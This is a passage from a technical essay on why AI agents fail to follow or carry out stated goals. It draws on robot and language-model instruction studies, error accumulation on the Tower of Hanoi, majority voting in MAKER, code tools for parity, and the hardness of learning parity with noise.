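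In 295 trials, the follow score was at least 90% for instructions that named the type of object, its color or a simple position such as "left". Instructions about size, shape and order each made up less than 1% of the training data:

| Type of instruction | Share of training instructions | Follow score, picking up | Follow score, placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.96% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Shape | 0.67% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
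| Order | 0.13% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

Descriptions of order include phrases such as "second from the left", so the robot could usually act on "left" but not on a phrase that combined it with counting. Rarity alone does not explain the scores, because shape was rarer than size and the robot handled shape better. The AgiBot team did not vary the frequencies independently, and a phrase about order also requires comparing several objects.

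Longer prompts cause another difficulty. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used robot model, on two jobs: putting certain items in a storage box and closing it, and putting an object on a plate or in another container. The robot succeeded more than 80% of the time on each job alone. It also did well when the instructions for the two jobs came one after the other, even with unfamiliar verbs and nouns. When a single prompt contained both jobs, its performance nearly collapsed, although all the objects were familiar from training. It typically tried to put everything in the storage box and never started the second job.

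Xu, Zhu and colleagues attribute such failures to the training data. A recording of a robot contains many images but only one instruction, and the images alone often reveal what to do next. Their method, action expert pretraining (APT), first uses data without text to train the part of the network that produces movements, then adds the instructions. A robot trained this way handled the combined prompts well.

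The problem is clearer in a simulation where the instruction was changed to name a different object in the same scene. π0.5 succeeded in at most 1% of trials in each of four groups of tasks, while the best version of APT succeeded in 12% to 62%. If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, a function g(x) that ignores the instruction fits the data as well as an interpreter I(d, x) does. The examples then do not determine the interpreter, so unlike the SQ barrier, this problem remains even for a learner with unlimited computing power.

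Language models also have trouble with several requirements in one prompt. An and colleagues tested this with InFoBench, which splits each of 500 instructions into separate requirements. A Llama model with 8 billion weights met 77% of the requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after training on responses alone. One prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The model trained on responses alone put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. Training on instructions paired with responses therefore teaches something that responses alone don't, at least about details.

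Small error rates matter more as requirements accumulate. If a model meets each requirement with probability 0.77, independently of the others, it meets all five of five requirements only 27% of the time. The 0.77 figure is for small models from 2024. Current models do better, but even at 99% per requirement, the chance of meeting all of fifty requirements is about 61%.

### Complete project briefs

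*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on much longer descriptions, taken from paid freelance work. Its 240 projects cover areas such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each has a written brief, the necessary files and the work a professional delivered. The professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. An agent gets the brief and the files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

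In October 2025, the best agent passed this test on 2.5% of the projects, or about 6 of the 230 that Mazeika and colleagues keep private for scoring. This figure doesn't cover newer agents. Direct comparisons between agents already showed steady progress, but all of them fell well short of the professionals.

The score counts misread briefs and poor execution alike as failures, so it cannot be used to tell how many failures came from misreading. It also covers only relatively clear descriptions. The professional who did the work supplied the brief, to ensure that it contained enough information, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people.

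Even so, the briefs leave out some things that matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that detailed checklists were often inadequate for scoring, especially in design, because an agent's work could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards. An agent has to know these standards already, just as it has to know what the words in the brief mean.

### Unknown words, new combinations, ambiguity and lack of skill

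An agent can fail because it does not know a word, can't handle a new combination of familiar words, lacks the necessary skill, or was given an ambiguous description. SQ hardness can in principle explain some cases of an unknown word or a missing skill, but it is not a good explanation for any of the failures described here.

Unknown words were a problem for π0.5. In a real-world test, it succeeded in 27 of 30 trials with objects from its training data but in only 11 of 20 with new ones, while the APT robot succeeded in 29 of 30 and 17 of 20. A model can still succeed with an unfamiliar name if the text supplies everything the task requires, as the stories with made-up object names illustrate. SQ hardness does not explain π0.5's failures, because a network can learn a vegetable's name from a few captioned pictures, without decoding long combinations of unknown words. If no training text explains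 a term, such as a family's private name for a dish, the information is missing and no learning method can recover it.

The robot that could handle "left" but failed on "second from the left" had trouble combining direction with order. Since 0.13% of the training instructions mentioned order, a developer would have to collect about 770 more instructions from the same mix to get one more example. This is a lot of work, but the work doesn't double with every word added to the description, as it does with every extra bit in a dense parity. Partial progress is also measurable when a robot finishes the first of two jobs, whereas a nearly correct guess at a secret parity does no better than chance. Some unusual combinations already work. In one demonstration by the AgiBot team, the robot put a cup into a shoebox on request, even though a shoe was next to it.

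A description is ambiguous when two or more functions fit it. If two users write "make the logo more modern" and want different things, an interpreter that returns the same result to both will disappoint at least one of them. More training can improve its guess about what most people mean, and an agent can ask the user, but no learning method can extract a preference from words that do not express it. SQ bounds are relevant only if the agent then has to learn the missing part, an unstated target, from examples or feedback.

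Lack of skill is easiest to see when the robot touches the right object and then drops it. Over 295 trials, the AgiBot robot's follow score was 83.1%, but its success rate was 72.9%. In a smaller experiment, robots trained with two different methods both had a follow score of 95%, but one picked up the object in 22.5% of trials and the other in 37.5%, so the descriptions did not cause the low pickup rates.

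A skill could in principle be hard to learn for SQ reasons if it required the network to compute a dense parity without intermediate steps. Robot skills do not seem to be like this. When the AgiBot Research Team increased the final-stage training data from 300 to 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours, the average success rate on a hundred tasks rose from 17.1% to 22.6%, 27.3% and 44.1%. A network trained on a dense parity would have stayed at chance. The robot failed to close a zipper in all 240 trials, but the training data contained only 16.4 hours of zipper closing, and the task required gripping a tiny slider with one arm while holding the item still with the other.

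## Carrying out the description: the model's own steps, code and tools

An agent can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. For example, someone who knows how to count the lit lights on a list can lose count, especially if the list is long. The argument's fourth premise is that an agent can write such a computation as code and have a computer run it. How much this helps depends on how reliably language models carry out a procedure without code, and on how much the network still has to do when it uses code.

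### Failure with the algorithm in the prompt

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of n disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The rule for choosing the next move stays the same and fits in a few lines.

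Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at about eight disks, or 255 moves, and with more disks their accuracy fell to zero. They usually stopped well short of their length limits, so they don't seem to have failed for lack of space. As they neared the point where accuracy reached zero, they wrote less reasoning for longer puzzles.

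Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it. The collapse still came at roughly the same number of disks. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. Following an algorithm should take much less computation than finding one, so they conclude that the models have trouble following logical steps.

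The algorithm is part of the goal description here. If the models had only lacked a method, adding it would have helped. They might have misunderstood the algorithm, or understood it and made a mistake somewhere in several hundred moves. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error around move 100, which suggests that it had a workable rule. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a similar test in which the model has to write the first c moves. The ten disks have randomly assigned labels, so a memorized solution doesn't help. Accuracy collapsed again as c grew, and the curve fit a formula for small random errors that accumulate.

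Accumulated slips don't explain all the errors. With 12 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50, earlier than with ten. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the number of disks would not affect when the first error tends to occur. In another puzzle, River Crossing, the same model produced only about four valid moves of an 11-move solution, and a rare slip would be unlikely to occur that early. Shojaee and colleagues did not test River Crossing with an algorithm in the prompt, and they suspect that the web contains few examples of its larger versions.

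### Execution measured by itself

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolate execution by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt supplies the knowledge as a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of many five-letter words. Each turn supplies the plan as one or more of these words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task is like keeping the running parity of the listed lights, but with a total instead of "even" or "odd".

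All but the smallest models completed the first step almost perfectly. But by the 15th turn, the best model in this test, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights that answered without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Small error rates add up here as they do with several requirements in one prompt. If each step is independently correct with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. At 99% per step, 100 steps succeed 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. The number of steps a model can complete with probability s is about

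H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement of less than one percentage point on a single step can therefore multiply the length of a feasible task by ten. Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the formula gives these chances of a perfect solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
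|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

This affects how we should interpret sudden failures. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly, often by more than half. They argue that a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But in the 99% column of the table, success falls from 73% with five disks to almost zero with ten, although the accuracy of a single move stays the same. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for the Tower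 of Hanoi. We should therefore expect an abrupt collapse from a model that applies the right rule with occasional slips.

In practice, accuracy per step does change. Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was, even in models with more than 200 billion weights. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may come from pretraining, since text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect.

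Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers and get the total right at least 80% of the time, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. At that rate, a 20-disk solution would still contain about a hundred errors.

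### Voting on every move

Better models can complete longer tasks, but so can systems that correct errors before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, MAKER, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER splits the 20-disk puzzle into 1,048,575 single moves. For each move, a language model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and an ordinary program passes both to the next call. No call includes a long history, which prevents self-conditioning.

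For each move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, greater than one half, and that all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability

P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap right and wrong votes. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by k. It is less likely than the original by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k, because it contains k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones. Every winning sequence has such a counterpart, so the odds in favor of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. For s moves, the chance of a perfect solution is

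P(no errors) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Without voting, a model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.99 has a chance of less than 10^−4,500 of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. With voting and a required margin of k = 3 votes, the odds that a given move is right rise to 99³ = 970,299 to 1. The expected number of errors is then 1.08, and the chance of a perfect solution is 34%. With k = 4, the odds are about 96 million to 1, the expected number of errors is 0.011, and the chance of a perfect solution is 98.9%. Each move takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average from 3.06 to 4.08. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

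Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not write out extended reasoning. Its error rate per move was lower than the one in this example, so a margin of three was enough for an estimated 95% chance of success. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model misreads one particular position most of the time, more votes only confirm the mistake. MAKER therefore discards answers that are misformatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these often come from confused reasoning. About 10% of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of shorter ones. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of sampling and voting.

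MAKER shows how much the software around a model can contribute to finishing a long task. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of more than 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call this software the harness and conclude that it often limits task length more than the model does. In MAKER, the harness keeps track of the position, orders the steps and corrects errors. The model only has to map a strategy and a position to the next move, so each call tests whether it understands the procedure without requiring it to carry out every step. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counts as one step. They leave open how a system could find a good way to divide a task on its own.

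### Parity with and without code

More recent models still make surprising mistakes when they have to compute parity by themselves. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026), GPT-5.2 had to answer without writing out any steps. It gave the right parity for every string of up to four bits, but answered "odd" for 11000, which contains two 1s. It also multiplied all pairs of numbers up to 126 correctly, but its answer to 127 × 82 was off by 100.

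*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning, on a harder problem that contains a stated parity. The function has many terms and outputs the parity of the number of terms that equal 1. A term equals 1 if its own switch is on and three particular bits out of twelve are all 1. The prompt states the first g terms and gives 32 examples in which every later term is switched off except the next one. The model has to find the three bits in that next term from 220 possibilities.

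To solve the problem, one computes the parity of the stated terms in each example and removes it from the output. The remaining value shows whether the new term equals 1, and the 32 examples usually reveal which three bits it uses. About half the stated terms are switched on in each example, so with 255 stated terms, a model working by hand has to evaluate about 4,000 terms across the 32 examples. The table gives the number of correct answers.

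| Stated terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs with code ended in server errors. The problem requires some inference as well as execution, so it isolates execution less cleanly than the running totals do. But going from 15 terms to 255 mostly adds calculation, because the method stays the same and a solver needs no more examples.

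Koplow and colleagues also tested whether smaller Qwen3 models still needed to run a program once they had written it. After a model had solved one problem by writing and running a program, the researchers gave it the next problem with the program and its output still in the prompt, but no longer let it run code. Accuracy was at most 0.4%, about the same as guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. Even with a correct program in the prompt, the models could not reliably carry out its steps themselves.

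For the hundred lights, the program is very short. Let S be the list of thirty lights and let x be the current pattern, with 1 for a lit light and 0 for an unlit one. In the programming language Python, the computation is

`sum(x[i-1] for i in S) % 2`

This adds up the values of the listed lights and takes the remainder after division by 2, which is 0 for an even total and 1 for an odd one. The "−1" is there because Python numbers positions from 0, while the user numbers the lights from 1. Another line can turn the remainder into a button press.

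The MicroPy network had to run its programs itself. Here, the network only has to copy thirty numbers, express "an even number" as a remainder of 0, and pass the pattern of lights to the computer. Apart from the amount of copying, the translation is the same for three lights as for fifty, even though the two parities differ enormously in how hard they are to learn from examples.

The translation can contain errors. If the network copies each number correctly with probability 99.9%, it copies all thirty correctly 97% of the time. One wrong light gives a program that agrees with the right one on only half of all patterns, and leaving out the "−1" is just as bad. Such errors are easy to detect because they change so many answers. If someone works out the right answers for ten random patterns, a program with one of these errors has about a one in a thousand chance of matching all ten. A correct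 program stays just as reliable after a million button presses.

Code therefore changes what the interpreter has to learn, but it doesn't eliminate C(I), the resources needed to train it. The network still has to learn what the words in d mean and how to express them in code. If it could learn those meanings only from long combinations with unknown effects, as in the k-fold composition task, access to Python would not reveal them.

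The agent also has to use the code. Sato points out that a calculator could in principle remove the limit on multiplication, but that a model may work out a small product itself and get it wrong. It may also skip a calculator call to save space or make a mistake when it uses the result.

### What a tool adds

A calculator, a notebook and a Python interpreter do not all extend a network in the same way. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a network with a fixed B bits of memory as a controller with at most 2^B internal states. The controller reads its input, then sends commands to a tool and receives replies.

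Zubić and colleagues prove that a slightly larger controller can replace a tool that has finitely many memory states and a fixed, finite set of commands and replies. The controller tracks the tool's state along with its own, which takes about log₂ M extra bits for a tool with M states. For example, a tool that records the parity of the input has two states, so one extra bit and a small constant amount of memory can replace it.

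The result changes if the tool is a tape of unlimited length, even if the controller can only read a cell, write in it or move to an adjacent one. A finite controller with such a tape can carry out any computation. For example, suppose the controller has to decide whether two strings of n bits are equal. Without a tool, it needs a different state for each of the 2^n possible first strings, because if two of them led to the same state, it would give the same answer for both, whatever the second string was. For n = 100, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 states. With a tape, one fixed controller can compare strings of any length by marking off matching bits one pair at a time.

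In the cases Zubić and colleagues analyze, the gain from adding a tool depends on the tool's memory and interface, not on the controller. The interface matters because even a tool with one bit of memory could perform unlimited computation if it accepted commands of any length and could process them in any way. A Python interpreter accepts whole programs as commands, so the result about fixed sets of commands does not apply to it.

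These theorems describe what a system can compute, which for parity differs greatly from what training can find. A parity tool adds almost nothing to what a network can compute, yet gradient descent does not find a dense parity from final answers. When the description states the parity, code helps because training no longer has to find the function and the computer does not miscount.

*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies what state space models can learn. These models process text with a fixed amount of memory, whereas a Transformer's memory grows with the text. The paper proves that writing out reasoning does not let such a model solve tasks whose range of possible answers keeps growing, such as adding longer and longer numbers. The model's distribution over answers depends only on its memory state when it starts writing the answer, so it can produce no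 more distributions than it has states. A single tool call before the answer doesn't help, for the same reason. Repeated calls do help, because the model can store results outside itself and fetch them one piece at a time while it writes the answer.

Malach and colleagues prove that, with repeated tool calls, suitable training data exist for every computable task of this kind, and that a simple algorithm can learn from these data to solve problems of any length with a small error rate. Like Joshi and colleagues' learner, the algorithm collects a Turing machine's rules from worked examples, but here a memory tool serves as the tape. The algorithm collects the rules by matching strings rather than by gradient descent.

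Experiments with ordinary training gave similar results. Mamba, a state space model, added 1,000-digit numbers without error after training on additions of numbers with up to five digits. Transformers with the same training did not generalize this way. Mamba also learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers by one- or two-digit numbers after training with up to ten digits in the longer number. The improvement was smaller on the Tower of Hanoi. After training with up to eight disks, the best of ten Mamba models solved 49% of puzzles with 12 disks, which take 4,095 moves.

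In the arithmetic and puzzle experiments, the training data contained every tool command in a correct solution. As with other forms of step supervision, someone who already knew the algorithm had to write the program that generated these commands. With the tool, the network could apply a rule to much longer inputs than those in training, but it still had to learn the rule and when to issue each command.

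A model can also have a useful tool and fail to use it well. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tests agents on scientific discovery in simulated environments and gives them a notebook, because earlier measurements eventually drop out of the model's view. In long investigations with 12 to 20 stages, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 32 times, using its whole budget each time. In 29 of these failures, it wrote fewer notes than the notebook could hold. In the other three, it filled the notebook only after the measurements it needed had dropped out of view. These tests don't measure how well an agent follows a supplied plan, because the agent has to plan its own investigation, but they suggest that extra memory helps only if the controller has learned what to store.

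### What code cannot supply

Code can't make an intractable problem easy. The program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long, but with 64 disks it has to produce about 1.8 × 10^19 moves, which would take 585 years at a billion moves per second. No program can do better, because every solution needs at least that many moves. So a goal can be out of reach even when it has a short description and a short, correct program.

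An agent's failure to achieve a goal does not count against the strong orthogonality thesis if no agent can feasibly work out how to achieve that goal, as with the hash of the universe.

Dense parities, by contrast, are easy to compute but hard for gradient descent to find. When a user states such a goal, writing code largely removes this difficulty, because the agent can then carry out any computation that its computer can finish in time. The goals that remain computationally infeasible are roughly those already exempt from the thesis.

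This comparison needs a much stricter definition of "tractable" than the one Malach and colleagues use, because an agent has limited time to act. They call a function tractable if some Turing machine computes it and then stops, however long that takes, so the puzzle with 64 disks counts as tractable. An agent may also partly achieve an intractable goal. For example, a delivery company may have no feasible way to find the shortest route through hundreds of towns, but a program can often find a good one quickly.

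Some steps are easy to compute once a judgment has been made, but nobody knows how to write that judgment as a program. Sinha and colleagues use the example of an agent that books flights. Code can compare prices and departure times, but the agent also has to read airline reviews and decide which flight suits the user. They note that such reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a tool, so the model has to perform some steps itself.

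A program can call a language model for each such judgment and handle everything else, as MAKER does. The model can then still make errors on single steps, but these often do little harm. An agent that reads 200 reviews with 99% accuracy misreads about two of them, which will rarely change the choice of flight. The formula p^t applies only when every step must be right, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks tolerate a few errors.

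Voting can remove random slips from these judgments, but not a misunderstanding that most of the votes share. If a model judges some kind of case correctly only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by four lowers its accuracy to 16%. Free-form answers are also harder to vote on, because two good ones rarely match word for word and something has to decide which count as the same. The check that works for the parity program requires known right answers, and for a question of taste only the user may be able to give them.

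An agent may also have a suitable tool without knowing what it does. In *OpaqueToolsBench*, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) distinguish between tools with missing or inaccurate documentation and tools that are too complex for anyone to document fully, such as search engines. In one test, they remove the descriptions of ordinary functions and give the functions meaningless names. In another, the agent plays chess with the help of several programs that suggest moves. The programs all accept the same input, but some play much better than others, and the agent has to discover which.

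The program here depends on facts that the prompt does not contain, so even an agent that writes good code has to try the tools and observe the results. Hallinan and colleagues' method, ToolObserver, alternates between attempting tasks and having a language model revise the tools' descriptions based on the results. It outperformed earlier methods by an average of 18.6%.

The behavior of an undocumented tool is an unstated target, but an agent has an advantage over a learner that receives random examples. Suppose a tool reports the parity of a secret subset of a hundred switches. The agent can turn on one switch at a time, see whether the answer changes, and so find the whole subset in about a hundred calls. The SQ barrier does not apply because the agent chooses the inputs and sees each exact reply. A search engine has no such simple rule. According to Hallinan and colleagues, even its creators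 may not know the best way to use it, so an agent's description will remain incomplete however many queries it tries.

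## When nobody states the goal: finding it from examples or reward

An interpreter lets an agent act on any description it understands. If nobody supplies a description, the agent has to work out the goal from examples of correct behavior or from rewards. Representing a goal and identifying it are separate problems. An agent with a perfect interpreter for lists of lights can pursue any of the 2^100 possible goals about a hundred lights, but the interpreter gives it no information about which one the user wants.

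### A reward that depends on a hidden list

Suppose the agent sees a pattern of lights, presses a button, and gets a reward of 1 for the correct button and 0 for the wrong one. The correct button depends on a secret list S of thirty lights. The agent picks a list T with probability p(T) and presses the button that I(T, x) returns. If T is the secret list, the agent always earns the reward. With any other list it earns the reward half the time, so

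expected reward = 1/2 + p(S)/2

Policy gradient methods, the version of gradient descent that reinforcement learning uses, change p in the direction that raises this number. Suppose each list has an adjustable score and p(T) is proportional to e^score. If all N = 2.9 × 10^25 lists start out equally likely, raising the score of S increases the expected reward at a rate of about 1/(2N), or 1.7 × 10^−26. Raising the score of a wrong list lowers the expected reward by a far smaller amount, which is the same whether the list has twenty-nine correct lights or none. Random guessing is no better, since an agent trying a billion lists per second would need about 900 million years to try them all.

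Kim and Suzuki's proof about parities contains an extreme version of this failure. With high probability, an adversary can answer every gradient request with the average gradient over all possible targets. Training then produces the same network whichever parity is correct. Yet if someone told the list to an agent with the interpreter, the agent would earn the full reward from its first press.

With two buttons, a reward of 0 identifies the correct button as clearly as a reward of 1. Rewards for longer outputs contain less information. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama model 16 input bits and had it write 16 pairs of bits. The model could choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second had to be the parity of that bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. The reward was 1 if the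 whole output was correct and 0.1 if only the format was. A random output in the right format has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. After ordinary training on 1,024 correct outputs, reinforcement learning never raised the model's reward above 0.1.

Amani and colleagues' own method, AdaBack, starts each attempt from part of a correct output and lets the model finish it. If the model succeeds often enough, the next attempt starts from a smaller part. At first the model has to write only the last pair, and guessing succeeds half the time. The model learned the whole task this way in under 700 iterations. But someone who already knew the rule had to supply the correct outputs, as with the worked steps for a secret parity.

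### Solving for the list

The rewards for the hundred lights contain enough information to find S, and an agent that can store them and run code can extract it. Let s_i be 1 if light i is on the list and x_i be 1 if it is lit. Each press and its reward reveal whether the number of listed lights that were lit is even or odd, which gives one equation:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = r (mod 2)

Here r is 0 for even and 1 for odd. The agent knows r and every x_i, so the only unknowns are the hundred values s_i.

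A smaller case has three lights. When lights 1 and 2 are lit, the count is odd, so s₁ + s₂ = 1. When lights 2 and 3 are lit, the count is also odd, so s₂ + s₃ = 1. When all three are lit, the count is even, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Adding the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the list contains lights 1 and 3.

Gaussian elimination does this systematically for any number of unknowns. With 110 random patterns of a hundred lights, the chance that more than one list fits is below one in a thousand. The calculation takes about a million operations on single bits, which an ordinary computer can do in a small fraction of a second. The statistical query (SQ) bound for parity does not apply because the program adds particular examples to one another, which a learner that receives only averages cannot do.

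The network's weights do not have to change either. The agent can save the result as a text description of the previously unstated goal and pass it to its interpreter. But the agent has to suspect that the rule is a parity before it sets up the equations. If the button depended on whether more than half of the listed lights were lit, elimination would return contradictions or a wrong list.

### Why wrong labels make the problem hard

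Feedback usually contains mistakes. In the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, each label is wrong with some probability η, independently of the others. Noise makes little difference to a method that uses averages, since it only multiplies every correlation with the label by 1 − 2η. Elimination is much more fragile because it adds equations together. A sum of L noisy labels is wrong with probability

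(1 − (1 − 2η)^L) / 2

At 10% noise, this is 18% for two labels, 45% for ten and 49.999% for fifty. For a hundred lights, elimination typically adds together about fifty equations to find each s_i, so its answers are almost no better than coin flips.

The agent could instead pick a hundred examples at random, assume their labels are all correct, work out the list from them, and check it against further examples. At 10% noise, a batch is free of errors about once in 38,000 tries. Only 29% of batches determine the list uniquely, so the agent needs about 130,000 tries on average. An agent that can run code can easily do this, so noise doesn't stop it from finding a list of a hundred lights. But with a thousand lights, the chance of an error-free batch is 1.7 × 10^−46, too low for this method to work in practice.

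In general, this chance is about e^(−ηn). If η is (ln n)/n, the chance is about 1/n, and retrying works. If η is (ln n)²/n, the chance shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), researchers conjecture that LPN is already hard at noise rates of about this size.

Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a better method in 2000. It looks for small groups of examples whose patterns cancel on most positions, so each final equation combines fewer noisy labels. Its running time grows like 2^(n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent, and it needs a similar number of examples. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) still uses this method and a 2005 variant as the baseline for its algorithm for a related problem.

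If only k of the n bits matter, the agent can also test subsets of size k. For 10 bits out of 100, there are 1.7 × 10^13 such subsets. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* gives a faster method for some low noise rates and puts the running time of earlier methods at no less than the number of subsets of size k/2, which is about 75 million here. So a computer can handle this case too, but the running time still rises steeply with k. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm brings the exponent of n in the running time below a constant times k, even with unlimited examples.

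The LPN assumption is that no efficient algorithm solves the problem at a fixed noise rate. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) uses a strong form, in which no efficient algorithm can even predict the noiseless parity noticeably better than chance. Unlike an SQ bound, this assumption applies to every efficient method, including any efficient program an agent could write. The paper uses it to prove that no efficient learner can work out certain simple random text generators from their inputs and final outputs. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) uses noisy parities to construct environments in which reinforcement learning is harder than supervised learning. In these environments, an agent that reached a particular state much more often than an agent acting at random would help recover a secret key.

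The main evidence for the assumption is that decades of attempts have not produced a fast algorithm. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a foundation of cryptography, but whether it follows from the worst-case hardness of some problem remains a central open question. Such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026, AI models refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long it takes to solve logic puzzles called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains one of the algorithms, and OpenAI announced another. However, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. 3-SAT is a different problem from LPN, but the example illustrates that refuting a hardness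 conjecture need not make any practical case easier.

Even for noisy parity, the known limits are still changing. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) studies equations that each involve only k unknowns. With three unknowns per equation, 10,000 unknowns overall and 0.1% noise, its new algorithm reduces the number of equations needed from about a million to about 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The improvement relies on a 2009 result, and AI found the connection. Bangachev also points out that the standard low-degree polynomial method for predicting hardness is wrong here because it doesn't cover algorithms that use elimination. SQ bounds have the same limitation when the learner can use code.

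### Searching for a program with a language model

An agent rarely knows in advance that the hidden rule is a parity, so it has to search for the kind of rule as well as its details. Singhal and colleagues tested whether a language model can do this. Their method, LLM-PV, works as follows:

1. Collect 200 labeled examples and set aside 100 of them.
2. Show the model the other 100 and ask it for a concise Python function that explains the labels.
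3. Repeat the request until there are up to five programs, without telling the model how earlier ones performed.
4. Discard duplicates and programs that fail to run.
5. Run the rest on the held-out examples and keep the one with the fewest errors.

They then measured its accuracy on 10,000 new inputs. Four of the thirteen tasks were parities, taken over all the bits, the first half, three random bits and ten random bits. In two others, the label depended on whether a string contained a particular pattern. Five more involved recognizing palindromes, balanced brackets, prime numbers, numbers that become prime after adding 47, and graphs with many separate pieces. The last two were parities of transformed inputs. One transformation updates each bit using its neighbors, and the other is SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function whose output looks random.

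The table gives percent accuracy on inputs with 100 bits or digits. For trained and fine-tuned networks, it shows the best of three models on each task.

| Method | 10-bit parity | Palindromes | Primes | Primes after adding 47 | SHA-256 parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained from scratch | 51.3 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 50.7 | 49.7 | 58.9 | 60.3 | 51.2 |
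| GPT-5-Thinking predicting labels, with tools | 79.0 | 91.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 | 46.0 |
| GPT-5-Thinking writing programs, no tools | 50.4 | 50.0 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 50.2 |
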